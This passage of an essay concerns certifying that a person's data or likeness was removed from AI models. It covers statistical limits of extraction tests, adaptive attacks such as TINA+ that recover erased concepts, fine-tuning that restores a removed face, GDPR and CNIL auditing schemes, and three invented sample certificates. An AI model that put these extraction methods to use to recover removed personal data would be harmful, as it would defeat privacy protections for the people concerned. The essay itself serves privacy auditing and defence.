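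Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to extract the caretaker's biography, and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of failures. Even at a success rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

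| Failed attempts in the test | Success rate still possible | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. If testers write three prompts and run each one 100 times, they have made 300 attempts but tested only three prompts. Even if none of the three ever works, the same formula with 3 in place of 300 gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of similar prompts that would work.

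The calculation doesn't hold against a determined attacker. If one prompt in 100,000 makes the model recite the biography every time, a test with 300 randomly chosen prompts will miss it 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can read the model's probabilities may notice that one wording makes the right next word slightly more likely, then keep that wording, vary it and check again. Because they use each failure to choose the next prompt, their attempts aren't independent and their chance of success keeps changing, so there is no single p for the formula to limit. Once they find the prompt, they can post it online, and anyone who uses it will succeed on the first try.

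The formula also can't cover a method that the testers never used. No number of failures with the five prompt attacks would have predicted TINA+'s 94% on the model from which STEREO had erased Taylor Swift. A certificate should therefore give a percentage only for random attempts of a stated kind. For adaptive attacks, it should report the methods, hours and computing power used, without converting them into a probability.

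Failing to extract the biography means little unless the same test can extract it from a model that still contains it. The simplest control is to run the test on the model as it was before the removal. If testers recover the biography 240 times in 300 attempts from the old model and never from the new one, something has changed. If they never recover it from either, the test is probably too weak to show whether the removal worked. Another option is to plant "canaries", invented facts that the developer adds to the training data and later tries to extract. The developer could plant biographies of invented caretakers, remove half of them in the same way as the real one, and test all of them. The developer has to plan this before training, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which the results depended heavily on the design of the canaries and prompts.

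On questions about her illness, the unlearned model should match a control model trained without her data, not score zero. Suppose, as before, that the unlearned model answers "arthritis" 32 times in 100 and the control 30 times. The margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so the unlearned model could still be 15 points more likely to give the right answer. With 10,000 questions to each model, the margin would shrink to about 1.3 points. These margins don't include variation between retrained controls.

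### How much risk is too much

Even with a precise estimate, the company needs a threshold for deciding whether to sign. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) discusses how certain someone must be about a person's census answer before it counts as revealed. Near-certainty clearly counts, but the paper raises the question of whether 99%, 95% or 50% should too. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) acknowledges that statisticians usually judge risk qualitatively when balancing protection against usefulness. The limit of 0.09 for clinical trial reports is a rare exception, but it applies to matching a record, not to extracting a fact from a model.

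The EU's AI Act similarly requires the remaining risk of a high-risk AI system to be "judged to be acceptable", as Marino and colleagues note. A company that wrote only "the remaining risk is acceptable" on a certificate would be giving its opinion without the evidence. It should report the result for each method, then say separately whether it considers the risk acceptable and why. The caretaker can then disagree with the judgement without disputing the measurements.

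### PANAME and GDPR certification

The most substantial official effort to standardise such tests is French. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, announced an 18-month project with the national cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital regulation and a research programme. The partners are building a software library of privacy tests, at least partly open source, because existing attack code is scattered across research papers and often needs a lot of work before a company can use it.

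In early 2026, the CNIL and its partners invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library on their own models, without payment (CNIL, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)*, 2026). They asked applicants which attacks they wanted to run, such as membership inference or model inversion, and whether the library would load the model's weights, send it queries through an internal connection or use predictions computed in advance. Applicants could also say whether they were able to supply comparison models, which some attacks need. The trial was due to start in April, and the partners planned to publish the library in the autumn. They do not appear to have published results by early December.

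A shared library would let two auditors run the same test on the same file and compare their results, which would be an improvement. But PANAME is meant to help decide whether the GDPR applies to a model. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a measure of how much a model leaks overall may not be enough to answer one person's request. The trial's rules also require participants to ensure that no decision about an individual is based on the results. Testing also creates a privacy risk, since a tester who looks for the caretaker's biography may extract somebody else's.

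The GDPR has its own certification system, in Articles 42 and 43. Regulators or accredited bodies can certify that an organisation's processing of personal data complies with the regulation. Certification is voluntary, lasts at most three years, and ends early if the organisation stops meeting the criteria. It doesn't reduce the organisation's legal responsibility.

These schemes certify what an organisation does with data, and the regulation contains no test for whether someone's data has been removed from a model. The focus on conduct may make the schemes more useful here, because a certification body could examine how an organisation searches for copies, retrains its models and keeps its training records. Thudi and colleagues think unlearning needs this kind of audit. The body could then certify the procedure, and a separate test report could cover each model.

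The narrower checks that researchers proposed in 2026 could be used in such a report. However, Zhao and colleagues' release system has not covered the full weights of a large model, and Yang and Yeung's comparison with never-learned facts can only reject bad candidates.

### Copies and derived models

Publishing a corrected version doesn't change existing copies of the old one. The developer's obligations for those copies depend on how it distributed them. If it runs the model only as a service, it can replace the model on its own computers. If it gave the weights to particular companies, the GDPR requires it to tell them about an erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, the CNIL would have the developer send those companies the updated version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only that version.

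If the developer made the weights public, it only has to take reasonable steps to inform others who are responsible for using them. It can't realistically reach everyone. Meta's Llama models had been downloaded more than a billion times by March 2025. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include automatic updates, like those in other software, but expect bandwidth and weak enforcement to be obstacles.

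Derived models are harder still, because people fine-tune a published model, merge it with others and publish the result, and a new version of the original doesn't correct these copies. The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod that traces which models were derived from which. The CNIL's *AI* (2026), a notice about the tool's latest version, explains that someone who finds personal data in one model can look up which others may have inherited it. Genmod updates weekly from public data on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so it can't show models that companies keep private.

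The developer in the actor's case could attach to its certificate a list of models known to derive from the old version, and state clearly that it has tested none of them. The certificate should also exclude models derived from the new version, because anyone can fine-tune the certified weights on photographs of the actor, and the resulting model will draw him however well the developer removed him.

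### Expiry and later success

Some HIPAA experts already put expiry dates on their findings. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) argues that statistical agencies must keep evaluating their protections because the risks change. They change quickly for AI models. The first TINA test appeared in March 2026 and its corrected version in August, so even the GDPR's three-year maximum would be far too long for a test result. Six months or a year seems more reasonable. A statement about which documents the company used in training needs no expiry date, though the company must correct it if someone finds a missed copy.

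An attack on a different system can also be a reason to review a certificate. TableBuilder, an Australian tool, answers questions about census data and adds a little random noise to each answer. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) concluded that an attacker could cancel out TableBuilder's noise by averaging enough answers, although for ethical reasons it demonstrated the attack only on synthetic data. The Australian statistics office acknowledged that the attack related to TableBuilder. By the same reasoning, an attack that defeats a removal method on one image model should trigger new tests of every model certified with that method.

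Organisations don't always respond so readily. When researchers in Melbourne attacked a method that the ONS had tried, *Statement by the Office for National Statistics* called the method "only one small, old experimental component" and said the overall approach was secure. That may well have been right, since breaking one safeguard doesn't defeat all the others. But an organisation has an obvious interest in giving this answer, and outsiders can't easily check it.

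The certificate should name a reviewer other than the developer to decide whether a reported success in recovering the removed person or concept counts. The developer should suspend the certificate while the reviewer investigates. If the success is genuine, the developer should withdraw the certificate, tell the person concerned and repeat the tests after any repair. Where the weights are public, withdrawing the certificate corrects the statement but does not protect anyone from copies already downloaded.

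### Would certificates give false assurance?

Critics could fairly object that most people will notice the word "removed" and ignore the conditions. A developer might quote the certificate in an advertisement or use it to turn away further complaints. It could also choose an easy test, or repeat a test until the model passed. If each attempt to recover the removed content has a 1% chance of success, a test of 100 attempts finds nothing 37% of the time. A developer who runs that test up to five times and reports only a clean result has about a 90% chance of getting one.

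Developers already say that they have removed things from their models, but usually without giving a version, a method or a date, which makes the claims too vague to refute. If a company states that testers with access to the model's weights failed to recover a particular biography by four named methods before 1 December 2026, a researcher can repeat the tests or try a fifth method, and a court can ask whether the statement was true.

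The limited claim is better, but only if the developer can't separate it from its limits. The developer should register its test plan before testing starts, report every run, and state the main limitation in the same sentence as the claim. "Does not appear in response to ordinary prompts" is hard to use in marketing, which makes it harder to misuse. If regulators let developers shorten it to "certified free of" the actor, the critics would be right and it would be better to have no certificate.

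### Three sample certificates

The versions and figures below are invented.

| | Caretaker | Actor | Painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | A biography page, 11 copies and 3 other passages | Any face that a named program matches to him at a stated score | 412 listed paintings, but not other people's imitations |
| **Model** | Chat model 5.1, identified by hash, with web search off | Image model 3.2 in two file formats, each identified by hash | Image model 4.0, identified by hash |
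| **Claim** | The company trained 5.1 without these passages, and testers did not recover the biography | Tested prompts do not produce his face, but people can restore it by further training | The developer trained 4.0 without these paintings, but it can still imitate her style |
| **Attackers** | Chat users, and an outside laboratory with the weights | Anyone with the weights, 50 photographs and a rented processor for a day | None, because the claim concerns training records |
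| **Tests** | Laboratory: 0 recoveries in 3,000 random attempts, against 2,400 from the old version; 40 hours of adaptive attacks also failed | Laboratory: 0 matches in 3,000 random prompts; 43 in 50 pictures after further training | Outside auditor checked the records and searched for copies |
| **Remaining risk** | Up to 0.1% per random attempt; unknown for new attacks; the model may guess her illness | High for anyone willing to train the model | The search may have missed copies |
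| **Expiry** | 12 months for the tests, none for the training statement | 6 months | None |
| **After a later success** | An outside reviewer decides; the company tells her, adds a filter and retests | The developer withdraws the certificate and posts a warning beside the download | If someone finds a missed copy, the developer corrects the list and excludes it from the next training run |

The caretaker's certificate is the most useful of the three because the company retrained the model and the same test had worked on the old version. Shortening the certificate to "the model knows nothing about her" would still be wrong.

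The actor's developer may not want to sign a document saying that people can bring back his face in a day. If so, the developer should also stop telling the public that he is no longer in the model. The painter's certificate is the easiest to defend, since a competent auditor can check nearly all of it, but the model can still imitate her, which is what she had asked the developer to stop.
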